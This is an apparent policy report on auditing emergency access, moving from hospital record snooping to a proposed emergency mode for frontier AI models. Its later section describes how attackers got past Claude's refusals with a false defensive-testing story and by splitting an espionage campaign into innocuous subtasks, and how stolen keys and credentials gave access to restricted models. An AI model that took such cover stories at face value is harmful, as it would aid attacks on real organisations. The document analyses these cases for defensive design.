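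Some hospitals check a random sample, as Bravis did. More often, they review a particular record because a patient complains or a colleague reports a suspicion, or they check everyone who opened a celebrity's file after the celebrity comes in for treatment. Most monitoring programmes start by responding to reports like these, and so find violations only after the damage, according to Bluesight's *Guide to Patient Privacy Monitoring in Healthcare*. Bluesight has an interest in saying this because it sells monitoring software, but the Dutch cases fit its description.

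Many hospitals also use simple rules that flag an access when the employee and the patient share a last name, an address or a department, or live close together. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied these rules at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On an average working day in 2017, staff opened records about 192,000 times, and the rules flagged about 460 of those. If each flag took half an hour to investigate, the hospital would need 29 people working full time. Most of that work would clear innocent staff, since people often treat patients who happen to share their last name.

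A proper investigation can take much longer than half an hour. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) used data from two Boston hospitals where security officers made phone calls, sent e-mails, interviewed the suspect's supervisor and searched several record systems. Officers can generally handle no more than a few hundred cases per review period. The hospitals logged 34.1 million accesses in six months of 2009, and the officers judged 1,504 of them, or about one in 22,700.

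Patients can do some of this checking themselves if the hospital shows them the log. A patient may recognise the name of a former husband's new partner when a reviewer would not, and at Bravis the patient's request for the log exposed the secretary. But patients usually don't know the intake nurse or the radiologist who read their X-ray, so a list of names without explanation can alarm them for no reason.

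Studies seldom report how long it takes a hospital to confront an offender. In the e-mail trial, the hospital contacted staff on the night of the access, whereas the secretary at Bravis kept looking at records for four years.

Discipline varies too. After the Boston study, the hospital system investigated people the software had flagged. One faced dismissal, and others got warnings and retraining. The hospital also ran an education campaign, because some employees hadn't known the rules forbid opening a relative's record.

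### Clearing accesses that have an explanation

Since nearly all accesses are innocent, a hospital can shorten the reviewer's list by removing those with an obvious reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, look for the reason in the hospital's database. If Dr Dave opens Alice's record and the appointments table shows that she had an appointment with him, the software marks the access as explained. If her appointment was with Dr Mike, the software can still explain the access when another table shows that both doctors work in paediatrics. Each explanation must form a chain from the patient, through the database, to the employee who opened the record, so an appointment with an unrelated doctor doesn't explain Dave's access.

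Fabbri and LeFevre tested the idea on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. They began with four explanations for an access: the patient had an appointment with the user, the patient had a visit with the user, the patient had a document written by the user, or the user had opened the patient's record before. Together these explained 90% of accesses.

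Most of that came from the last explanation. When the researchers looked only at the first time each user opened a given patient's record, the other three explained about 11%. Because appointments name the doctor but not the nurses who work with that doctor, the researchers had the software group employees who tend to open the same patients' records. One group matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students training there that week, whom a list of departments would have put elsewhere. With these groups added, the software explained over 94% of all accesses on the test day.

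That is a large reduction, but explaining 94% of a week's 4.5 million accesses would still leave up to 270,000 unexplained. Many of those would be innocent. For example, nurses who place intravenous lines work all over the hospital, and the database the researchers used didn't record why each of them had treated a patient.

A more serious weakness is that an explained access can still be improper. If the software had missed the Bravis secretary's first look at the patient's file, it would have cleared the next 78 because she had looked before. A nurse snooping on a patient in the same ward could pass as a member of the treatment team. The Michigan test was unlikely to reveal this problem because the researchers created fake accesses by pairing employees with patients at random. Such pairs rarely have any connection, whereas real snoopers often look up people they know.

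Fabbri and LeFevre later added diagnoses as a source of explanations. By 2017 the method had become a commercial product. It filters out 95–99% of accesses, according to the developer's own figure on a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017). The same idea suits emergency overrides, and *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* proposes looking for accesses with no corresponding medical task.

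### Detectors that learn from past cases

Software can also learn from cases that reviewers have already judged. In 2011, Boxwala and colleagues used the Boston data to train a program to score how suspicious each access was. The program learned how much weight to give clues such as whether the employee was a physician, whether the patient was a VIP and whether the two shared a last name.

When Menon and colleagues reran this kind of program on pairs of one improper and one proper access, it scored the improper one higher about 97% of the time. Their own method, which also learned which groups of staff and patients tend to appear together in violations, reached 99%. It found, for example, that snoopers often opened the records of patients who had been dead for more than a year.

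These scores probably overstate how well the software works. About one in eight of the judged accesses was improper, a far higher share than in ordinary hospital work. The officers also chose suspicious employees first and then sampled what they opened, so each person's accesses in the data were either all improper or all proper. They tended to pick conspicuous cases, too. A program trained on such data learns to find the snooping that reviewers already find, and may also miss the employees who snoop carefully enough to escape them.

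Newer detectors often don't need judged cases, because they learn what normal access looks like and flag departures from it. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to compress each access pattern and then rebuild it. A pattern the network rebuilds badly is probably unusual. Their detector scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of misuse found with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. But they tested it on artificial logs, and note that tests on real ones are rare.

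Unusual access isn't necessarily improper, since emergencies are unusual almost by definition. Imprivata's *Securing EMR data with access monitoring* also points out that a system looking for people who open ten times the normal number of records will miss someone who opens a single file out of curiosity.

### Why most alarms are false

A highly accurate detector can still waste most of a reviewer's time. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports about 99% accuracy on data from a UK hospital. Suppose a detector flags 99% of improper accesses and 1% of proper ones. Suppose also that a hospital the size of Vanderbilt runs it on every access, and that one in 10,000 is improper. The second column below shows the same detector run only on emergency overrides, assuming that they make up 0.1% of accesses, as in Australia, and that 2% of them are improper.

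| | All accesses | Emergency overrides only |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses a day | 192,000 | 192 |
| Improper accesses | 19 | 4 |
| Improper accesses flagged | 19 | 4 |
| Proper accesses flagged | 1,920 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 67% |

If a program screened all accesses, reviewers would clear about a hundred innocent employees for every snooper they found. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a program, since one that never flagged anybody would be right 99.99% of the time. If it screened only overrides, the list would be short and two in three alarms would be real. A separate override log therefore helps reviewers, as long as staff don't need the override for routine work. But most of the Bravis secretary's snooping would not appear in such a log.

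Tests on artificial logs often hide this problem by including far too much misuse. Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated 500 sessions and planted suspicious behaviour in 99 of them. Simple rules found all 99, and about 85% of their alarms were correct, so they wrongly flagged about 17 of the 401 normal sessions, or 4%. If one session in 10,000 were improper, the same rules would raise more than 400 false alarms for each real case.

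### A trial of e-mail warnings

The best evidence on deterrence comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which reports a trial at the American medical centre that flagged 444 employees in 2018. On the night of the access, the hospital e-mailed 219 of them to say that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. It sent no warning to the other 225, and disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

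| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The 90 repeat offenders who got no warning committed between three and four further violations each, nearly all against the patient they had looked up the first time. Fabbri and LeFevre's repeat-access rule would clear these repeat lookups. A hospital using that rule should accept a repeat lookup as explained only if the first one had a good reason.

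An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, but the trial covered only one hospital and followed employees for seven months at most. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The title describes the trial as nonrandomised, but according to the text, the hospital selected the warned employees at random.

More importantly, everyone in the trial had already been caught snooping. The results show that a quick warning stops most people from snooping again, but not how many would never have snooped because they knew about the monitoring. Some warned employees may also have switched to a colleague's login, as the Bravis secretary did, and the system might then have missed them.

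The e-mail could have worked both by alerting snoopers that somebody was watching and by informing people who didn't know the rule that they had broken it. The Boston hospital's experience with relatives' records suggests that some people don't know the rule. A warning corrects an honest mistake whatever the penalty, but people who already know the rule need a reason to expect consequences.

### When a penalty deters

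In the simplest model, a person weighs what they would gain from misuse against what they expect to lose. A penalty deters them when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and punished, *L* is the loss if that happens, and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a nurse is tempted to use an emergency override to read a former partner's record, and a look is worth $500 to the nurse. Losing a job and nursing licence would cost $100,000 in earnings, and a formal warning would cost the equivalent of $1,000. If one in four offenders who are caught loses both job and licence and the rest are warned, the average loss for someone caught is $25,750. Suppose also that reviewers recognise half of the improper overrides they check.

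If the hospital checks 1% of overrides, the nurse's expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × $25,750, or about $129, and snooping is worth it. At 5%, the expected loss rises to $644 and snooping is no longer worth it. The break-even point is just under 4%. A hospital could check that many without a large staff, because the nurse has so much to lose.

Suppose a newspaper offers $20,000 for a celebrity's record. Even if the hospital checked every override, someone who sold the record would have an expected loss of only $12,875. To deter the sale, reviewers would have to recognise more of the misuse they see, or the hospital would have to dismiss more of the people it catches. If reviewers recognised every case and every offender lost their licence, checking a little over 20% of overrides would be enough. The model works much less well for an outsider with a disposable identity, who has little to lose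 at any rate of checking.

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but real people may not treat the two as equal. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey with 303 usable responses at a large Taiwanese medical centre, found that both the severity and the certainty of punishment predicted whether staff intended to follow the rules. People can overstate their intentions, however. The e-mail trial measured behaviour, and its warning worked without any punishment during the trial, although recipients may well have expected some.

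Deterrence depends on how likely staff think they are to be caught. A hospital that reviews a lot of access but never tells staff about it will catch people without deterring many. Some snoopers, such as a jealous former partner, may not weigh the risk at all.

### Spreading a fixed number of checks

The formula treats the chance of detection as given, but reviewers have limited time, and staff can switch to whatever the reviewers neglect. Researchers study this problem with audit games. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that first commits to a chance of checking each kind of access and to a level of punishment. The employee knows both and chooses the most rewarding violation. The hospital anticipates this choice when it picks its plan, so a good plan doesn't depend on secrecy.

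Suppose an employee gains 2 points from looking at a celebrity's record and 1 point from looking at a neighbour's, and loses 10 points if caught. Each day brings 100 suspicious accesses of each kind, and reviewers have time to check 20 in total. If they check only celebrity accesses, the expected penalty for those is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which cancels the gain, but employees will switch to neighbours' records because no one is checking them. If reviewers check 15 celebrity accesses and 5 neighbour accesses, either kind of snooping brings an average net gain of half a point. No other split of the 20 checks leaves employees with a smaller gain from their better option, and removing the gain completely would take 30 checks.

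The hospital could instead double the penalty to 20 points, and 15 checks would then be enough. Blocki and colleagues count a harsher penalty as a loss to the hospital, because heavy punishment can create a fearful workplace and make people less productive. With emergency access, fear could also harm patients. Many of the Porto doctors who saw the warning screen already turned back, and a harsher penalty might make more of them turn back when they had a real need.

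*To Warn or Not to Warn* gives payoffs for Vanderbilt's alert types, from which one can calculate how often the hospital would have to audit each type to remove the incentive to snoop. A snooper who opens the record of a colleague in the same department gains 400 points if the access isn't audited and loses 2,250 if it is. The expected gain falls to zero when the hospital audits 400 ÷ (400 + 2,250), or about 15%, of these alerts.

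| Alert type | Alerts a day | Break-even audit rate | Audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same last name | 197 | 16.7% | 33 |
| Same department | 29 | 15.1% | 4 |
| Lives within half a mile | 140 | 15.3% | 21 |
| Same address | 11 | 19.4% | 2 |
| Same last name, within half a mile | 25 | 17.8% | 5 |
| Same last name and address | 15 | 12.3% | 2 |
| Same last name and address, within half a mile | 43 | 11.8% | 5 |
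| All | About 460 | | 72 |

On these numbers, auditing 72 accesses out of 192,000 each day would deter a rational snooper from all seven types. At an hour per audit, this would take nine people. The payoffs are assumptions, so the total is only a rough guide. The plan also deters only snooping that triggers an alert. The Bravis secretary, who lived with the patient's former partner, would probably have triggered none of these rules.

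Hospitals can't always move reviewers to where they are most useful, either. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several reviewers who can each audit only certain cases, such as managers who check only the people reporting to them. A manager with a quiet team may have time to spare while another can't keep up.

### Warnings at the moment of access

With a warning screen, the same number of audits can deter more snooping. In 2018 Vanderbilt introduced a break-the-glass screen for the records of celebrities and other public figures. Yan and colleagues ask when a hospital should show such a warning, given that it can audit only some accesses afterwards.

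In the example of alerts for colleagues in the same department, snooping stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 15%. Suppose the hospital has time to audit only 10% of these alerts. Without warnings, a snooper can expect to gain more than they lose, so all of the snooping continues. If the hospital instead shows a warning on 66% of the alerts, chosen at random, and uses all of its audits on those, it can audit about 15% of the warned accesses. A snooper who sees the warning does better to quit, and one who doesn't see it goes ahead. The hospital has then stopped two-thirds of the snooping with the same number of audits.

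The warning works here because an audit is more likely after it appears. If the hospital showed it every time, the audit rate after a warning would fall back to 10% and a rational snooper would ignore it. This may partly explain why so many employees in The Hague clicked through to the celebrity's file, at a hospital that rarely checked its logs.

Snoopers could try quitting whenever a warning appears and coming back until they get in without one. Yan and colleagues would keep some of the audit budget for people who make repeated attempts, since a withdrawn request also leaves a record. Honest staff are a harder problem, because some will see a warning, worry and abandon an access they need. Yan and colleagues count this as a loss, and when it is large enough, the best plan in their model shows no warnings.

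They tested the plan on 10.75 million real accesses from Vanderbilt, using simulated snoopers who responded as the theory assumes. The plan usually did better than plans without warnings. Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022), in *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, object that such models assume the hospital knows too much about the attacker. They propose a strategy that limits an attacker's gain, whatever the attacker does, but they too tested it in simulation.

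Yan and colleagues' model also assumes an audit always reveals the truth. If reviewers recognised only half of the snooping they audited, the hospital would have to audit 30% of warned accesses to make quitting worthwhile. With the same budget, it could warn only a third of the time, and two-thirds of the snooping would continue. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem for its own audit policies.

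## How do attackers pose as defenders?

Attackers pose as defenders by lying to an AI model, by deceiving the people who approve access, or by taking over a real defender's account. Some genuine defenders have also carried out attacks. The closest precedent for abuse of an emergency override is the forged emergency data request, in which a criminal poses as a police officer to get a technology company to hand over a customer's details without a court order. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an attack run through a stolen or fraudulent account in Anthropic's or OpenAI's verified access programmes, although outsiders did gain access to one restricted Anthropic model in April.

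### False stories told to the model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take.

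The operators got around Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the split hid most of the evidence that the cover story was false.

The operators' tools would not have exposed them either, since they mostly used the same standard open-source programs as real penetration testers. At the campaign's peak, they sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. By then the story had given the attackers enough time to launch their campaign, and Anthropic spent another ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

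Asking for proof of permission from the targets would probably have stopped this. A real testing firm has a contract with each organisation it tests, and the operators could hardly have produced 30 contracts. Checking only the operators' identity would have been weaker, because a state can register a company and staff it with real people. When someone claims to be responding to a breach, the provider can also check whether their activity fits that claim. Responders mostly study evidence from a single victim's systems, so someone who starts testing passwords at other companies is no longer doing what they said.

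It's unclear how often attackers tell such stories. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that total doesn't show how many of the users claimed to be defenders. The cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, include no second example of the claim. That is only weak evidence that attackers have dropped it, because the report is mostly about what they built and stole, with little on how they got the model to comply. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, is about scams and influence operations.

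Some attackers may not need to pose as defenders. OpenAI describes a set of accounts with suspected links to North Korea, though it could not confirm who ran them. Each account kept to one narrow task, such as setting up a private network on a Windows server. Thousands of ordinary administrators ask for the same thing, and nobody would expect them to explain why. An attacker would need an emergency override only for requests that the filters block, so a provider should expect the attackers who pose as defenders to be those with the more dangerous requests.

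### Forged emergency requests from the police

Police who want a customer's data from a technology company normally need a warrant or a subpoena. If somebody may soon die or suffer serious injury, they can instead send an emergency data request, which needs no court papers. The company must then decide quickly whether to answer.

In March 2022, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that hackers were sending companies emergency requests for customer data from police email accounts they had broken into. The hackers claimed that innocent people would probably suffer greatly or die unless the company sent the data at once. Bloomberg then reported that Apple and Meta had provided customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged requests in mid-2021. Its report, which the South China Morning Post carried as *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing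 as law enforcement officials*, adds that researchers suspected some of the hackers were minors.

Hackers used the data the companies gave away to harass the people it described and, investigators believed, to get past the security on their accounts and commit financial fraud. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Google and Twitter were also deceived, and criminals used the data to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexual material.

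An emergency override would put an AI provider in much the same position as these companies. The requester says that delay will cause serious harm. The provider shares some of the blame if it refuses a genuine request, but it helps a criminal if it grants a false one, and it has no quick way to check. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) counts roughly 18,000 police organisations in the United States alone, and no company can know the officers in all of them. An AI provider would have to recognise staff from far more businesses, most of which it has never dealt with.

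Discord's case is the most instructive because the company did check the request. Its staff correctly confirmed that it came from a genuine police account, but they did not establish who was using the account. Discord learned only later that a hacker controlled it.

Other companies have missed much cruder fakes. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a woman's home address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who posed as police and wrote from a ProtonMail account rather than a government one. He threatened her and then drove with a knife to where he believed she lived. Comparing his email address with the police force's own would have exposed him in a minute or so.

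Companies grant most of the requests they receive:

| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Share answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | July to December 2020 | 1,162 | 93% |
| Meta | January to June 2021 | 21,700 | 77% |
| Verizon | July to December 2023 | More than 36,000 | About 90%, counting all police demands |

Most of the requests are presumably real, so these rates don't show that the companies are careless. But a reviewer who sees one plausible emergency after another, and approves nearly all of them, will have trouble spotting the occasional fake.

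The number of emergency requests has also grown quickly. Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) counts 2,657 from EU authorities to eight large providers, including Google, Meta and TikTok, in 2018 and 28,608 in 2024. That is nearly an elevenfold increase, while all data requests rose about three and a half times. The factsheet gives no reason for the difference. Police may have learned that the emergency route exists, or started to use it for cases that could wait, as Norwegian hospital staff did with their override. Either way, reviewers now have to find forged requests among many more real ones.

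### A trade in fake emergencies

Forging these requests has become a business. In 2022, the head of one security firm said that hacked police email accounts sold for $10 to $50. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) later found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and promised refunds for failures. These prices come from different sellers in different years, but the gap suggests that buyers pay mainly for someone who can make the request work, rather than for the account.

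The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned companies that criminals "understand the need for exigency" and use it to cut short the recipient's analysis. The warning followed a rise in criminal forum posts about the technique. One criminal charged $100 to teach it.

Criminals cite emergencies that are hard to refuse. Kodex, which screens police requests for technology firms, reported in its *Q1 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that more forged requests were mentioning child abuse images to get past the usual checks. Its next report, the *Quarterly Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), called the trade organised crime. Kodex sells protection against such fraud, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the FBI's account is consistent with its reports.

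A reviewer can still catch a good forgery. PayPal turned down a forged request about a child trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI suggests checking such requests for details that don't fit, such as a foreign police force citing American law. This catches careless forgers but would do little against someone who copied a real request from a hacked police mailbox, as investigators think some of the hackers did in 2021.

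### What the companies changed

KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported in April that many security experts thought the problem was impossible to fix. Companies have nonetheless made fake requests harder to send, mostly by moving requests out of email and sharing what they know about the senders.

Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, founded Kodex in 2021 to help companies catch fake police requests. Police officers must register with its portal before they can send requests to the companies that use it. The portal gives each officer a score, which rises with a history of valid requests. When one company spots a fake, Kodex can block the sender from trying others. By November 2024, 60 companies sent all their police requests through Kodex.

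Over the previous twelve months, Kodex had handled 1,597 emergency requests, and 485 of them, about 30%, failed a second check. It had also suspended nearly 4,000 police users. The 30% doesn't measure fraud, because an honest officer can fail a check over a wrong form or an unanswered phone, and a skilled impostor can pass one. The sample is also small compared with the more than 36,000 emergency requests that Verizon alone received in six months. Still, the results suggest that a second check catches many problems that the first one misses.

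A score based on history can't distinguish an honest officer who has never sent a request from an impostor with a new account, and an emergency override would mostly serve first-time users. Criminals can also build up a history on purpose. Donahue gives the hypothetical example of an impostor who first asks a company only to freeze a bank account. Freezing the account reveals no information and makes the company feel helpful, and a few days later the impostor asks for the money. In the same way, an attacker could use an AI provider's emergency mode for something harmless, pass the review, and come back with a worse request.

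Portals also give criminals a new target, the registration process. By 2024, sellers were advertising hacked or fraudulent Kodex accounts, though Donahue said that having an account didn't mean a user could send anything. Paganini (2025) reports in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)* that Google found a fraudulent account in its portal for police requests in September 2025. Google disabled the account before anyone had used it to send a request.

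In 2021, Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced a bill that would require American courts to put digital signatures on certain orders, such as those authorising surveillance. This would expose forged court orders, but not forged emergency requests, which have no court order to sign. Police officers could sign their own requests, but this would help only if a thief with their email password couldn't also get the signing key.

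The simplest effective check is to call the police station, using a number the company found itself, and ask a supervisor whether the officer sent the request. This stops a hacker who controls only the officer's mailbox. The FBI recommends contacting the originating authority whenever a reviewer has doubts. According to guidelines Bloomberg quoted in 2022, Apple "may" contact the officer's supervisor. A company that calls only when something looks wrong will miss the most convincing forgeries.

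The companies have still kept the emergency route open. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Unit 221B, pointed out that staff who were free to respond quickly had "quietly saved lives", and that in each failure somebody had been trying to do the right thing. An AI override would rarely save a life so directly, so a provider can more easily insist on the phone call.

### Sham companies and borrowed identities

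Criminals can also apply for approval under a false business name. Brute Ratel is a tool that imitates an attacker inside a network, and its developer checks the identity of professional testers before selling it to them. In 2022, BleepingComputer reported, citing the head of a threat intelligence firm, that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up sham American companies to pass this check.

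Looking up a company's registration would not stop such a buyer, because a sham company can be properly registered. The seller would have to look for signs of a real business, such as past clients or staff with a traceable career. A seller of software licences can wait the days this takes, but that is too slow for an emergency override, where a more practical test is whether the provider already knew the company before the emergency. The freight company might have paid for its account and used it for ordinary work for a year, and a gang would have to start long in advance to build the same record.

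Checks on individuals have a similar weakness. In its September report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group it calls GTG-50020. The group led victims to fake verification pages that relayed everything to a real identity check. The victims completed the check honestly, and the group took over their verified sessions. It also had software that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and got through automated identity checks. Anthropic doesn't report that the group used either method against an AI provider's verification programme. But a photo ID and a live selfie show only that a real person took part at some point, and that person may not know what they were approving. Tying the approval to a physical key the applicant holds would make a captured session much less useful.

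### Defenders who attack

An attacker with a real security job doesn't need to pose as a defender. In 2025, US prosecutors charged an incident response manager and a ransom negotiator from different security firms with taking part in BlackCat ransomware attacks. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and BlackCat's developers let other criminals use their ransomware for a share of the proceeds. The two men pleaded guilty that December. According to the Justice Department, they and a third man attacked several American companies in 2023, and one victim paid about $1.2 million. The attackers kept 80% of that and split it three ways.

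Both men could have passed any check of identity, employer or experience, but confirmation from a victim would have been harder to get. If each override required an authorised person at the breached company to confirm that the company had asked this responder for help, an insider could not open one for a company that hadn't hired them. They could still open one for a real client and use it against somebody else, and only a review of the logs would show that the work didn't match the case. The threat of losing their career would deter many insiders, as it does hospital staff, but $320,000 is a much stronger temptation than a look at a neighbour's file.

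A professional record is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another. A different attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. On an application form, those payments would look like proof of responsible work.

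The insider can also be an organisation. Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes, so they can protect their customers. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether this programme had leaked, because attackers were already exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software when the first fixes came out. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers could have found the flaws themselves. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese members sample attack code and would send them a written description instead.

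If there was such a leak, more vetting would not have prevented it, since the members had already passed vetting. Microsoft responded by sharing less. An AI provider can do the same by letting an emergency mode explain an exploit that a responder has found, but not write a better one.

### An intruder with the defender's account

Suppose the freight company's intruder has taken over an administrator's email and computer. The intruder asks the AI provider for an emergency override in the company's name. The company, its account and the emergency are all real, and the intruder can attach genuine logs to prove the emergency.

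Attackers posing as defenders are a worse problem for an emergency override than for most other kinds of access, because the provider would be taking instructions from a company just when there is good reason to doubt who controls the company's accounts. The person who caused the breach has the best evidence of it, so requiring stricter proof that a breach has happened would not help.

Intruders already take over their victims' AI accounts. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI keys from several organisations they broke into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. GTG-50020 switched its work to a victim's keys as soon as it obtained them. A lone activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners'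 own.

Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives the thief free computing and also hides their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. On an account with relaxed safeguards, the thief would also face fewer blocks. During a real incident, the provider would expect many requests containing attack code from the account's owner, so the thief's requests would stand out less than usual.

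Victims of account theft may notice only when they get the bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was charged $25,000 for use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud. In both cases, thieves resold access to ordinary accounts. A thief who wanted only a few answers from a less restricted model would add almost nothing to the bill, so the victim might not notice.

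Stronger logins prevent some account takeovers. The account setting that OpenAI requires for individual applicants replaces passwords with passkeys or physical keys, shortens sessions, and alerts the user to each login, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, so a thief who has only the defender's password or mailbox can't get in. Organisations may instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI then relies on that system, which an intruder may have taken over.

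These measures do much less against an intruder who controls the defender's computer. Malware can wait for the defender to log in and then use the open session. It can also copy API keys, which programs use without logging in. Anthropic's rule that verified customers replace their keys every week would have cut the ShinyHunters criminals' three weeks to one at most, if they couldn't steal the new key too. Anthropic describes one credential thief whose software kept collecting new sessions from victims' devices even after the victims reset their accounts.

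To stop an intruder who is already inside a company's network, the provider needs to reach somebody through a channel the intruder doesn't control. It could require approval from a device that has never been on that network, or it could phone the company, which would also have protected Discord. The company must have registered the phone number before the breach, because an intruder could supply a new one during the incident.

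Strong protection can also lock out the real defender, and an attacker who can't use an account may still be able to keep its owner from using it. OpenAI's support staff can't restore an account that uses the new setting, so a responder who has lost the physical key and its backups has no quick way back in during a breach.

### Has anyone abused the AI companies' trusted programmes?

The nearest known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 40 companies in April 2026 so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the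 group also guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from an AI training company.

The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story on April 21. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group bypassed the approval process through a mixture of insider betrayal and shared credentials. Nobody in the group had applied as a defender, so this was not abuse of a verification programme for defenders.

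The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the unauthorized access to reliance on a contractor's environment instead of technical controls. That seems right, because if the model itself had accepted requests only from named people on registered devices, outsiders could not have used it just by knowing its address. The contractor's employee could still have misused the model, but sharing access would have been much harder.

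David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. By September, OpenAI's programme had about fifty times as many approved organisations and workspaces. Most have less powerful access than the Mythos group had, but at any of them staff might share a login or an attacker might break into a computer.

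Anthropic reports that criminal groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group, GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system and then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

Anthropic also says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the programmes are new and Anthropic broadened its own only in October, after that period ended. OpenAI found a fault in its verification of individual users, which shows that screening can fail, though the company has not said that anyone exploited the fault. An attacker who carefully used a real defender's account would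 be among the hardest cases for a provider to notice. The Mythos group's access seems to have become public because somebody familiar with it talked to a reporter.

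## How would an emergency mode for a frontier model work?

A workable emergency mode would rely on contacts whom a company registers before any breach. During a breach, two of these contacts would activate the mode from devices outside the company's network. For about a day, the model would analyse the evidence they supplied, but help with new attacks would stay blocked. No AI company seems to have published such a design, although existing access programmes include parts of it.

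Outside proposals are also incomplete. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that answers only when a user's verified credentials match the category of content requested, but leaves open how to verify those credentials. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a guide from the consultancy Gend, recommends "break-glass controls" for a small group that includes the head of incident response. These controls would govern access inside a customer's company and wouldn't change what the provider blocks.

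### Which hospital practices carry over

A hospital employs the doctors who use its override, so it has checked their licences and can later compare a doctor's stated reason with the patient's treatment. An AI provider sells to the people who would use its override, and it can't look inside the freight company to see whether anyone broke in. It can still decide in advance who may use the override and require each person to use it under their own name, as a hospital does. But it can check the stated reason only if somebody else who knows about the incident will vouch for it.

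Reviewing an override afterward protects less with an AI model than with medical records. Neither a hospital nor an AI provider can take back what it has disclosed, but a medical record exposes one patient, while an attacker can use a working exploit against every company that runs the same software. The drug cabinet is therefore a better example to follow than the record system. Safety bodies keep a short list of the drugs a cabinet may release on override, and a provider can keep a similar list of the kinds of answers its model may give in emergency mode.

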